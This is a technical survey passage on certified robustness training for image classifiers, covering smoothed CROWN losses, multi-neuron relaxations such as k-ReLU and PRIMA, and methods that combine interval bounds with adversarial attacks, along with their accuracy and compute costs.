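This average has no jumps. In the one-weight example with σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound at w = 0 has a gradient of about −3.5, so the optimiser can raise the bound by lowering w. However, the noise level has to be right. In one small network, σ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed a poor local minimum from the CROWN loss. A value 50 times smaller left the minimum in place, and a value ten times larger made the loss almost flat.

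Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues use two estimators.

**PGPE** (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) makes two copies of the network, one with random noise added to the weights and one with the same noise subtracted. It computes the loss for both and moves the weights towards the better copy, in proportion to the difference in loss. Balauca and colleagues use 128 such pairs, so each step needs 256 bound evaluations but no backward pass. PGPE therefore works even with bounds that have no usable gradient. However, 128 pairs explore only 128 directions, which is few even for their three-layer network, CNN3, with its 5,000 to 7,000 parameters.

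**RGS** (randomised gradient smoothing) computes ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the weights and averages them. This doubles the computation per step because it requires two bound evaluations, each with a backward pass. RGS does not reproduce the smoothed gradient when the loss has jumps. In the one-weight example, the gradient is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, so RGS gives an average of 0.5, which leaves out the drop.

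The table shows certified accuracy for CNN3. Balauca and colleagues verified every network with the complete verifier MN-BaB, so the results do not depend on whether the verifier uses the same bounds as training.

| Dataset and ε | Intervals, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | CROWN, PGPE | CROWN, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% | not reported |
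| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% | 41.14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% | not reported |

With smoothing, CROWN training overtook interval training at the smaller radii but not at the larger ones. PGPE started from adversarially trained networks, which might have given it an advantage. But interval training with PGPE also started from such networks and did worse than with ordinary gradients in all four settings, so the starting point alone does not explain CROWN's gains. RGS did at least as well as PGPE here even though it cannot detect jumps, which suggests that removing jumps does not fully explain the gains either.

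PGPE also allowed training with α-CROWN, which tightens the bounds by adjusting the lower slopes. On an MNIST network with only 1,100 parameters, α-CROWN reached 85.15% certified accuracy, compared with 85.00% for CROWN, but took more than three times as many GPU-hours per epoch.

### GPU time with smoothing

PGPE took 5.6 GPU-hours per epoch to train CNN3 on CIFAR-10 using Nvidia L4 cards, or about 840 GPU-hours for the full 150 epochs. A separate MNIST test started from a network with 94.02% certified accuracy. Training with 64 evaluations per step raised this to 94.07% in 88 GPU-hours, while training with 1,024 raised it only to 94.50% and took 1,192 GPU-hours.

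RGS was up to 40 times faster, which made it practical to train a five-layer network, CNN5. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with times in L4 GPU-hours. The RGS time is for 160 epochs, and the time for CROWN with ordinary gradients is half the RGS time. The CNN-7 time comes from Mao and colleagues.

| Network | Training method | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | Intervals | 45.36% | 1 |
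| CNN5 | MTL-IBP | 53.81% | 3.2 |
| CNN5 | CROWN, ordinary gradients | 53.16% | about 175 |
| CNN5 | CROWN, RGS | 54.91% | about 350 |
| CNN-7 | Intervals | 55.99% | 3.3 |

On CNN5, training with CROWN beat interval training by nearly 8 points without smoothing, and RGS added less than 2 points more. Tighter bounds can therefore produce better networks, even with ordinary gradients. But RGS beat MTL-IBP by 1.1 points and took about 110 times as long. Plain interval training of the larger CNN-7 certified more images than RGS did on CNN5, in about a hundredth of the time.

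RGS had a larger advantage over MTL-IBP on a wider version of CNN5, with 59.34% certified accuracy compared with 56.36%, but training took about 700 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. The RGS result was still below the 63.24% that Balauca and colleagues list for MTL-IBP on CNN-7. They could not train CNN-7 with CROWN because evaluating the bounds took too much computation, even without RGS, which doubles it.

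At larger radii, the extra computation improved results little or not at all. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CNN5 reached 25.25% with CROWN and RGS, and 29.12% with intervals. Starting RGS from the interval-trained weights gave 29.25%, 0.13 percentage points more than intervals alone. Balauca and colleagues suggest that training at large radii needs the stronger regularisation that loose bounds provide.

These methods are easiest to justify when the network has to be small, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system or an embedded medical device. A few more points of certified accuracy may then be worth a few hundred GPU-hours of training.

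## Multi-neuron relaxations: why they are used for verification and hardly for training

Every bound described so far encloses each ReLU separately. When several ReLUs depend on the same inputs, some combinations of their values can never occur, but separate enclosures can still allow them. A multi-neuron relaxation encloses a group of ReLUs together and rules out many of these combinations. Verifiers use such relaxations to certify images that CROWN cannot. A training loss would need them for every image at every step, and existing methods are far too slow for that.

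### What two separate enclosures miss

Take two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

$$z_1 = a + b, \quad z_2 = a - b, \qquad h_1 = \max(z_1, 0), \quad h_2 = \max(z_2, 0)$$

Both z₁ and z₂ range over [−2, 2], but they cannot both equal 2, because their sum is 2a. The largest possible value of h₁ + h₂ is 2.

The tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU is the triangle that Wong and Kolter used. Here its upper side gives the bound h ≤ z/2 + 1 for both units. Adding the two inequalities gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ a + 2, which allows a sum of 3 at a = 1. If b = 0, for example, both units output 1 there, but each triangle allows 1.5.

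Enclosing the two units together adds one more inequality:

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(z_1 + z_2) + 1 = a + 1$$

If both units are on, the left side is 2a, which is at most a + 1. If only one is on, the left side is a + |b|, which is also at most a + 1. If both are off, it is zero. The inequality therefore always holds, and it limits the sum to 2.

Suppose that a margin equals 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. Only the joint enclosure certifies it:

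| Enclosure | Largest h₁ + h₂ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −1.5 |
| One triangle per ReLU | 3 | −0.5 |
| Both ReLUs together | 2 | 0.5 |
| Exact range | 2 | 0.5 |

Choosing better slopes would not help the separate enclosures, because the triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU. This limit, called the single-neuron barrier, applies to intervals, CROWN and the convex adversarial polytope. Salman and colleagues (2019) measured its effect by computing the best possible single-neuron bounds for every neuron, which took an enormous amount of computation. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) reports that even these bounds closed little of the gap between faster single-neuron methods and exact verification.

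### k-ReLU: enclosing neurons in groups

The tightest enclosure of a whole layer would consider all its neurons together, but the computation grows exponentially with their number. Singh and colleagues (2019) proposed a compromise, k-ReLU, which encloses small groups of k neurons. Roth describes the procedure for one layer:

1. Divide the neurons into groups of k. Singh and colleagues grouped neurons whose triangles had similar areas.
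2. Bound the joint inputs of each group. A fast method such as CROWN computes an upper bound on every sum in which each input has the coefficient −1, 0 or 1. Leaving out the case where all are zero, this gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities.
3. Split the resulting region into 2ᵏ cases, one for each on-off pattern. Within a case, every output is a linear function of the inputs.
4. Compute the convex hull of all the cases, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. The hull has 2k dimensions, one for each input and each output.
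5. Add the inequalities that describe the hull to a linear program for the network, and solve it to bound later neurons or the margins.

In the example, step 2 gives a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The four cases are triangles that meet at (0, 0). Together they have five corners, and the hull of these corners and their outputs has five faces. Four of the faces are the lower sides of the two neurons' triangle relaxations (h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z₁ and the same for h₂), and the fifth is the joint inequality.

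Real layers have many more groups, and the work for each group increases quickly with k:

| k | Inequalities on the inputs | On-off cases | Dimensions of the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 242 | 32 | 10 |

Even small groups tighten the bounds considerably. For a fully connected network with layers of 200 neurons, Roth reports that groups of two reduced the volume of the output box by seven orders of magnitude compared with DeepPoly, a method equivalent to CROWN, and groups of three reduced it by nine. If the network has ten outputs, each side of the box is roughly five times shorter with groups of two and eight times shorter with groups of three. On the same network, k-ReLU certified 506 images, while an earlier single-neuron verifier certified 316.

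### PRIMA: approximating the hull

Computing the hull exactly is the step whose running time grows fastest. It can grow as nᵏ, where n is the total number of corners across the cases. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2021) reports that a standard algorithm took several minutes for a single group of four ReLUs, while its own approximation took less than 50 milliseconds.

PRIMA saves time by joining the cases back together one output at a time, so most of the hulls it computes have fewer than 2k dimensions. It also saves time by approximating each hull. The exact algorithm works in a dual description of the problem and adds inequalities one by one, and the number of corners can grow quadratically with each addition. PRIMA adds all the inequalities at once and keeps only some of the corners. The result is exact in up to three dimensions. In higher dimensions it may be slightly larger than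 the true hull, but it always contains the true hull, so the bounds remain valid.

Müller and colleagues compared the two algorithms on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, using groups of three. The approximation was 200 times faster on average, and its hulls were only a few percent larger. It also produced a quarter as many inequalities, which made the linear programs easier to solve. With the approximation, the whole verification ran eight times faster and certified the same number of images.

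The time saved on each hull allows PRIMA to use more groups, which can overlap. A set of 100 neurons contains 161,700 groups of three, so PRIMA limits how many neurons any two groups may share. If two groups can share at most one neuron, there are at most 1,650 groups. PRIMA processed about 400 groups for one image on the MNIST network. Müller and colleagues used groups of three in all their experiments because many small groups worked better than fewer large ones.

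Once computing the convex hulls became faster, the solver became the main bottleneck. It runs on a CPU and has to start again for every image. For fully connected networks, PRIMA also solves many smaller problems to tighten the bounds of individual neurons before it attempts the final proof.

### Verification times with PRIMA

Müller and colleagues tested each network on the first 1,000 test images. They ran the fully connected networks on a 20-core Intel Xeon Silver 4114 and the convolutional ones on an Intel i9-9900K with an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti.

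| Network | Training | Neurons | ε | Certified by k-ReLU | Seconds per image | Certified by PRIMA | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | Ordinary | 510 | 0.026 | 441 | 307 | 510 | 159 |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | Ordinary | 1,610 | 0.015 | 506 | 464 | 624 | 395 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Certified | 34,688 | 0.3 | 736 | 40 | 775 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,852 | 2/255 | 399 | 86 | 446 | 13 |
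| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | Adversarial | 62,464 | 2/255 | 459 | 346 | 483 | 176 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Certified | 107,496 | 8/255 | 245 | 91 | 249 | 64 |

On the first network, PRIMA certified 51% of the images, while fast single-neuron methods such as DeepPoly certified only about 16%. The time per image depends more on how the network was trained than on its size. PRIMA took 159 seconds per image on a network of 510 neurons after ordinary training, but 11 seconds on one of 34,688 neurons after certified training, which leaves fewer units unstable. Müller and colleagues point out that the tighter relaxation also gains less on such networks.

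DeepPoly and PRIMA can be compared more directly on a self-driving car's steering network with 107,032 neurons. At ε = 1/255, a GPU version of DeepPoly took 1.55 seconds per image and PRIMA took 130 seconds, 84 times as long. PRIMA reduced the certified error in the steering angle only from 10.35° to 10.17°. At ε = 2/255 it helped more, reducing the certified range of angles from 19.63° to 16.54°.

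Two years later, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, timed PRIMA on other networks. Its average times ranged from 54 to 912 seconds per image. On two CIFAR-100 networks, with 55,460 and 286,820 ReLUs, PRIMA exceeded the limit of 2,000 seconds on all 24 images tested. Zhong and colleagues then used CROWN to find the stable ReLUs for each image and merged or deleted them without changing the network's outputs. The reduced networks were about ten times smaller on average. PRIMA ran about twice as fast on them and certified 10 and 11 of the 24 images on the two CIFAR-100 networks.

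### Forty years of training

A CIFAR-10 run with 50,000 images and 160 epochs computes bounds 8 million times, once per image in each epoch. If each computation took 160 seconds, as on the smallest MNIST network, the run would take about 40 years on one machine. Interval training took Shi and colleagues about 1.1 milliseconds per image, or two and a half hours in total.

The 40 years are an illustrative upper figure. Training could stop the solver early, because any valid bound will do. Networks also become easier to bound during certified training, and at 11 seconds per image the same run would take just under three years. However, the MNIST network has only 510 neurons, compared with about 230,000 in CNN-7. Even after training with MTL-IBP, up to 7,900 of CNN-7's units were unstable, enough for more than 2,600 non-overlapping groups of three per image. A newly initialised network would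 probably have many more unstable units.

### Joint constraints in the backward pass

Later verifiers avoid the linear-program solver by building joint constraints into CROWN's backward pass. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, did this for MN-BaB, the verifier behind many of the certified accuracies in earlier sections. MN-BaB computes constraints in the same way as PRIMA and gives each one a multiplier γ, which can be any non-negative number. For the margin in the example, this gives

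$$m \;\ge\; 2.5 - h_1 - h_2 + \gamma\Big(h_1 + h_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_1 + z_2) - 1\Big).$$

The joint inequality ensures that the expression in brackets is never positive, so adding it cannot raise the bound above the true margin. The right-hand side is still linear in h₁ and h₂, each with coefficient γ − 1 instead of −1. The backward pass can therefore continue as usual. With lower slope 0, the results are:

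| γ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 |

The bound is the ordinary CROWN bound at γ = 0 and exact at γ = 1. Every value in the table is valid, so the program can improve γ with gradient steps on a GPU and stop at any time. Ideally, each neuron that needs bounds would have its own multipliers, but MN-BaB shares them within a layer to save memory.

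MN-BaB combines multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound. The constraints tighten the bounds, which settles more cases without further splitting. Since the number of cases can grow exponentially, this can save more time than the constraints take to compute.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which extends the method to constraints that link neurons in any layers, and to variables that record whether a ReLU is on or off. The constraints come from a standard mixed integer programming solver with branching switched off. The solver runs on CPUs while branch and bound runs on GPUs. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, taking less than 5 seconds each on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the winner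 of the 2021 verification competition.

These multipliers remove one obstacle to training. The bound becomes an explicit function of the weights, so gradient descent can use it without running a linear-program solver. But three large costs would remain:

- **Optimising the multipliers.** Each gradient step on γ needs another bound computation and its gradient. With α-CROWN, tuning the lower slopes alone more than tripled the time per epoch.
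- **Bounding the joint inputs.** A group of three needs 26 bounds, while separate enclosures need six, a lower and an upper one per neuron. If CROWN computes them, the backward pass carries more than four times as many rows for those neurons. Training CNN-7 with CROWN is already impractical without this increase.
- **Recomputing the hulls.** The constraints depend on the weights, so they may no longer hold after an update. PRIMA took about 10 milliseconds for a group of three sigmoid or tanh units. At that speed, 2,600 groups would take 26 seconds per image, or nearly an hour for a batch of 128 if processed one after another.

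A multi-neuron loss is therefore possible in principle, but probably not practical for CNN-7 with current algorithms. Using fewer groups would reduce all three resource requirements. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes this for verification, because computing joint bounds for every neuron still adds significant running time. It heuristically selects a small subset of neurons to bound jointly and encloses the rest separately. A training method could do the same, but it would also have to choose the neurons quickly.

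### Which functions a network can represent with exact bounds

The theoretical case for multi-neuron training concerns the functions that networks can represent. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives the exact output range for every box of inputs. ReLU networks compute continuous piecewise linear functions, and the paper examines which of these functions can be computed by at least one network for which the relaxation is precise.

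| Relaxation | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any | Several inputs, monotone and convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Yes | No | No | No |
| CROWN with a fixed lower slope | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not settled in this paper |

"No" means that at least one function of that kind has no such network. With several inputs, single-neuron relaxations cannot bound even the maximum of two numbers exactly on every box. The obvious network computes y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y)/2 + 1/2, so the upper bound on the output is 1.5 instead of 1. Baader and colleagues proved that every other finite ReLU network for the maximum also has a loose bound on some box.

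*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a joint relaxation does avoid it. The ReLU's output is at most 1 − y whether the unit is on or off, so adding y gives an upper bound of exactly 1. This constraint links the ReLU to y, which passes through a stable unit. k-ReLU would miss the constraint because it groups only unstable units, and this network has just one.

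Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove what they call the universal convex barrier: the bounds from multi-neuron relaxations can have arbitrarily large errors, even with the tightest possible convex enclosure of every layer. The same holds for constraints that span several layers, unless they cover the whole network. For example, suppose a layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex enclosure of that layer must contain the midpoint. If the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, the midpoint gives 0, although the true minimum in the paper's example is 1.

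They also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. This theorem is of limited use for training because the construction adds layers that clip the output to its exact range, which must be known beforehand. It also covers only one fixed input region, while Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box. Clipping would also help the triangle relaxation on a single region. Clipping the maximum at 1 lowers the triangle bound from 1.5 to 1 on the unit square, but on the smaller square from 0 to 0.5 the bound stays at 0.75, above the exact value of 0.5. A classifier needs good bounds around every image, so the maximum example is stronger evidence for joint relaxations than the general theorem.

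These results also do not show that single-neuron training must have low accuracy. An earlier theorem, which Baader and colleagues cite, states that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it and has interval bounds as close to exact as desired. The theorem does not guarantee that this network is small or that gradient descent can find it. Baader and colleagues hypothesise that, for a fixed architecture such as CNN-7, a tighter relaxation may still increase the number of useful networks that can be certified. This depends on solving the optimisation problems that made training with tighter single-neuron bounds less effective than training with intervals at large radii.

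No published training run appears to use multi-neuron bounds in the loss. Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest that such training may be more effective, but they leave practical algorithms to future work. It is also unknown whether the loss would be smooth enough to optimise. The faces of a hull can appear and disappear as the weights change, which might cause jumps like those in the CROWN loss. This could probably be tested on a network of a few thousand parameters, like the one Balauca and colleagues used to test Gaussian smoothing.

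## Combining interval bounds with adversarial attacks: the cost per step

The methods that now give the best results on most benchmarks combine interval bounds with an adversarial attack. The combined loss is lower than the full interval loss and usually closer to the true worst-case loss, but it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Each gradient step of the attack adds to the training time, and the methods differ in how many steps they need and how much of the network each step passes through.

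### How the four losses work

**SABR** (small adversarial bounding regions), introduced by Müller, Eckert and colleagues in 2023, computes the usual interval loss over a smaller box. A PGD attack first searches the allowed region for an image with a high loss. SABR then places a box of radius λε, for some λ below 1, near that image, always keeping the box inside the allowed region.

**MTL-IBP**, introduced by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues in 2024, computes an attack loss and a full interval loss and takes a weighted sum:

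$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

TAPS (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) splits the network in two. It uses interval bounds to compute a box containing the possible outputs of the first part, then runs an adversarial attack that searches this box for the values that maximize the loss after the second part. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel.

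**STAPS** combines TAPS with SABR. It runs an attack on the image, puts a small box near the result and applies TAPS to that box.

The two-input network from the earlier sections, with input (0, 1) and ε = 2, shows how these losses compare. Treat the output as a margin. Its true minimum is −33, at the input (2, 1.5). If every attack finds the worst point in its region, the methods give:

| Method | Region covered by intervals | Lowest margin |
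|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | None | −33 |
| STAPS, λ = 0.1 | Small box, first layer only | −34.2 |
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | Small box, whole network | −36.6 |
| TAPS | Full box, first layer only | −42 |
| Intervals | Full box, whole network | −56 |

SABR's small box has a radius of 0.2 and covers inputs in [1.6, 2] × [1.3, 1.7]. For TAPS, the first layer's outputs lie in [0, 7] and [0, 18], and the attack returns (7, 0). No allowed input produces that pair, so the result is below −33. MTL-IBP mixes losses instead of margins. With two classes and margins this negative, the loss is almost exactly the negative of the margin, so MTL-IBP gives about 33.2 with α = 0.01 and 44.5 with α = 0.5.

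The attack can also fail to find the lowest margin. Suppose it starts at the unperturbed input and changes each value by 0.5 per step, in the direction that lowers the margin. After two steps it reaches (0, 0), where the output and its gradient are zero, so it can go no further. SABR's small box around that point gives a lowest margin of −4.8, although the true minimum is −33. Restarting the attack from several random points makes such failures less likely, but multiplies the number of steps.

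*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* calls a loss expressive if a coefficient can move it continuously from the attack loss to the full interval loss. The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are both expressive, with coefficients λ and α respectively. For CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and α to 0.01 at ε = 2/255, and λ to 0.7 and α to 0.5 at ε = 8/255. Both methods are therefore much closer to plain interval training at the larger radius.

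### Counting the passes

Mao and colleagues count each attack step as one ordinary training step, T, so an attack with M steps takes MT. SABR then computes an interval loss and its gradient, which takes 2T, so the total is (M + 2)T.

They give the same formula for MTL-IBP. Strictly, MTL-IBP needs one more T, because it also updates the weights using the loss at the attacked image. For CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, they count 2T for the interval pass and another 2T for carrying the bounds back to the input.

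For TAPS, let t be the part of T spent in the first part of the network, which leaves T − t for the second. Intervals in the first part take 2t. In the second part, one attack with M steps and a final training pass takes (M + 1)(T − t), and TAPS runs a separate attack for every class:

$$\text{TAPS} = 2t + K(M+1)(T-t)$$

TAPS runs separate attacks because the certified loss needs a bound on each margin. The values that most lower the margin against "cat" generally aren't those that most lower the margin against "truck", so a single attack would give a poor estimate for most classes. SABR doesn't need separate attacks because one interval pass bounds all the margins. Loss fusion made the computation for linear bounds independent of the number of classes, but with TAPS the computation for the second part of the network depends on that number again.

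STAPS adds the attack on the image, for which the formula counts another (M + 1)T. The table gives the cost of a step in multiples of T, assuming that the first part of the network takes 90% of the time (t = 0.9T):

| Method | Formula | M = 24, K = 10 | M = 3, K = 10 | M = 3, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2T | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CROWN-IBP, fused | 4T | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial training | (M + 1)T | 25 | 4 | 4 |
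| SABR, MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 26 | 5 | 5 |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | 26.8 | 5.8 | 81.8 |
| STAPS | TAPS + (M + 1)T | 51.8 | 9.8 | 85.8 |

With this split, TAPS takes about as much compute as SABR for 10 classes but 16 times as much for 200, so the second part has to be small.

In CNN-7 for CIFAR-10, the 512-unit layer and the final layer make up about 11% of the multiplications. If the second part consists of these two layers, it contains one ReLU layer, the number Mao and colleagues used for TAPS at ε = 8/255. At 2/255, they put five of the network's six ReLU layers in the second part. Intervals then cover only the first convolution, and each of the ten attacks runs through about 99% of the network. With M = 24, the formula gives about 247T.

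### The formulas against measured training times

Mao and colleagues also published training times. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they used attacks with 8 steps and 3 restarts, so M = 24, and trained on a single Nvidia L4. The predictions for TAPS and STAPS below assume that the time spent in each part of the network is proportional to the number of multiplications in that part.

| Method | Predicted time ÷ intervals | Measured time, seconds | Measured time ÷ intervals |
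|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 12,000 | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP, fused | 2 | 27,000 | 2.3 |
| Adversarial training | 12.5 | 28,000 | 2.3 |
| SABR | 13 | 24,000 | 2.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 13 | 36,000 | 3.0 |
| STAPS | 27 | 45,000 | 3.8 |
| TAPS | 124 | 110,000 | 9.2 |

The formulas' prediction for CROWN-IBP is close, but their predictions for every method that uses an attack are far too high. They predict that SABR takes 13 times as long as interval training, but it took only twice as long. They also predict the same time for SABR and MTL-IBP, although MTL-IBP took 50% longer.

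The paper does not explain the mismatch, but its figures rule out some simple explanations. SABR's small box cannot be the main cause, because plain adversarial training shows the same gap. Without restarts, M would fall to 8, but the formula would still predict a factor of 5 for SABR. An attack step also needs no weight gradients, which saves roughly a third of its arithmetic. Even with this saving and no restarts, the predicted factor would be about 3.7.

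The formula works better on the other benchmarks. MTL-IBP used a single attack step with three restarts on every benchmark except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so M was usually 3.

| Dataset and ε | SABR, M | Predicted ÷ intervals | Measured ÷ intervals | MTL-IBP, M | Predicted ÷ intervals | Measured ÷ intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 30 | 16 | 8.6 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 15 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
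| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 24 | 13 | 2.0 | 24 | 13 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 30 | 16 | 3.7 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The predictions are roughly right with M = 3, but about 2 to 6.5 times too high with 15 or more steps. The formula therefore seems to overestimate the time each attack step takes. Under the formula, each step adds 50% of the interval training time, whereas in the SABR runs a step added between 4% and 25%.

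The lowest of these figures, 4%, comes from CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where another of the paper's comparisons also looks unusual. EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training with the same cost formula as the standard one, took 4.6 times as long as standard adversarial training on this benchmark, but about twice as long on the other four. Some of the runs may have differed in a way the paper does not describe, so the factor of 2 for SABR is probably not a good guide to other machines.

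Times from other code also suggest that attack steps take less time than the formula assumes. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports times for CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, on an Nvidia RTX 8000. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 98 seconds with an eight-step attack and 62 seconds with a single-step attack. The seven extra steps therefore added about 5 seconds each, and the rest of the epoch took about 57 seconds. An attack step took roughly a tenth as long as the rest, whereas the formula assumes half. This is only an estimate, because the two runs used different training schedules.

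### When the attack is worth the time

The table lists certified accuracy and training time for the networks that Mao and colleagues trained. The hardware differed between benchmarks, so training times are comparable only within a benchmark.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Hours | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Hours | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 55.99% | 3.3 | 35.28% | 3.1 | 19.82% | 19 |
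| CROWN-IBP, fused | 57.11% | 7.5 | 32.59% | 5.8 | 22.14% | 56 |
| SABR | 63.61% | 6.7 | 35.34% | 11 | 20.96% | 31 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 10 | 35.41% | 6.1 | 27.73% | 42 |
| STAPS | 64.21% | 13 | 35.11% | 28 | 22.31% | 92 |
| TAPS | 61.27% | 31 | 35.25% | 9.2 | 21.58% | 78 |

At 2/255, SABR certified 7.6 percentage points more than interval training and took about three hours longer, while MTL-IBP certified 8.4 points more and took just under seven hours longer. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained 7.9 points and took less time than CROWN-IBP. TAPS is hard to justify on either benchmark, since MTL-IBP was faster and more accurate. However, the MTL-IBP network takes about twice as long to verify at 2/255 as the interval-trained network.

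At 8/255, MTL-IBP took twice as long as interval training and certified only 0.13 points more. Over three random seeds, certified accuracy averaged 35.23 ± 0.18% for MTL-IBP and 34.99 ± 0.28% for interval training, so this small advantage is uncertain. Adding the attack raised accuracy on unperturbed (clean) images from 48.51% to 54.28%, but part of that gain came from poor tuning of the baseline. Kaulen and colleagues retuned both methods and found an interval-trained network with 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy. A comparable MTL-IBP network had 54.18% and 35.27%, which reduces the gain in clean accuracy to about 3 points.

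At 8/255, SortNet certifies 40.39%, more than any of these methods. It replaces the usual layers with distance functions that limit how fast the outputs can change.

The difference between the radii fits what Mao and colleagues found when they measured how strongly each method restricts a network to weights that suit interval bounds. At small radii, the methods with the weakest restriction certified the most images. At large radii there was no clear relationship, and relaxing the restriction too far could lower certified accuracy.

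For MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues found that using more than one attack step lowered certified accuracy in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A weak attack may be enough because certified training leaves few unstable ReLUs, which makes the loss smoother and the worst-case image easier to find.

Restarts also seem unnecessary. Kaulen and colleagues left them out to save time and reached 64.54% certified accuracy with MTL-IBP and 64.44% with SABR at 2/255. Both figures are slightly higher than those in the table, although the retuning changed many other settings too. On TinyImageNet, retuning raised MTL-IBP by nearly 3 points, to 30.67%.

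Small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better, because researchers in this field usually tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned on a separate part of the CIFAR-10 training set, every method did worse at 2/255.

### Newer losses that learn from an attacked network

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network already trained adversarially. Such a network has high accuracy but is nearly impossible to verify. A new network, the student, is trained to imitate the teacher, while an interval term keeps the student verifiable.

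*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduces CC-Dist, which builds on CC-IBP. CC-IBP mixes margins where MTL-IBP mixes losses:

$$m_{\text{CC}} = (1-\alpha)\,m_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}}$$

It then computes the cross-entropy from the mixed margins. CC-Dist adds a penalty when the student's last hidden layer differs from the teacher's. It uses the same α to mix the student's values at the attacked image with the student's interval bounds, then compares the mixture with the teacher's values.

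The teacher adds only a forward pass to each step, but it has to be trained first. The times below are for an RTX 8000, and those for CC-Dist include training the teacher. The accuracies are averages over six runs.

| Dataset and ε | CC-IBP, certified | CC-Dist, certified | CC-IBP, hours | CC-Dist, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.51% | 64.43% | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.89% | 35.05% | 4.4 | 5.2 |
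| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.45% | 27.61% | 15 | 25 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 13.56% | 14.12% | 86 | 120 |

On CIFAR-10, the teacher and the extra loss add about 17% to the training time, because a short schedule is enough for the teacher. On TinyImageNet the increase is 70%, mostly because the teacher needs more training. Certified accuracy improved by 0.6 to 1.2 points on three of the benchmarks, and the difference on the fourth, at 8/255, was within the uncertainty. Clean accuracy rose by 1 to 2.6 points on all four.

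Melis and colleagues use the teacher more simply in AD-CERT. They keep the interval loss of MTL-IBP but change the attack loss, which now trains the student's output on the attacked image to match the teacher's class probabilities for the original image instead of the correct label. They put the time per step at (M + 2)T + F, where F is one forward pass through the teacher. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, F is about a third of T.

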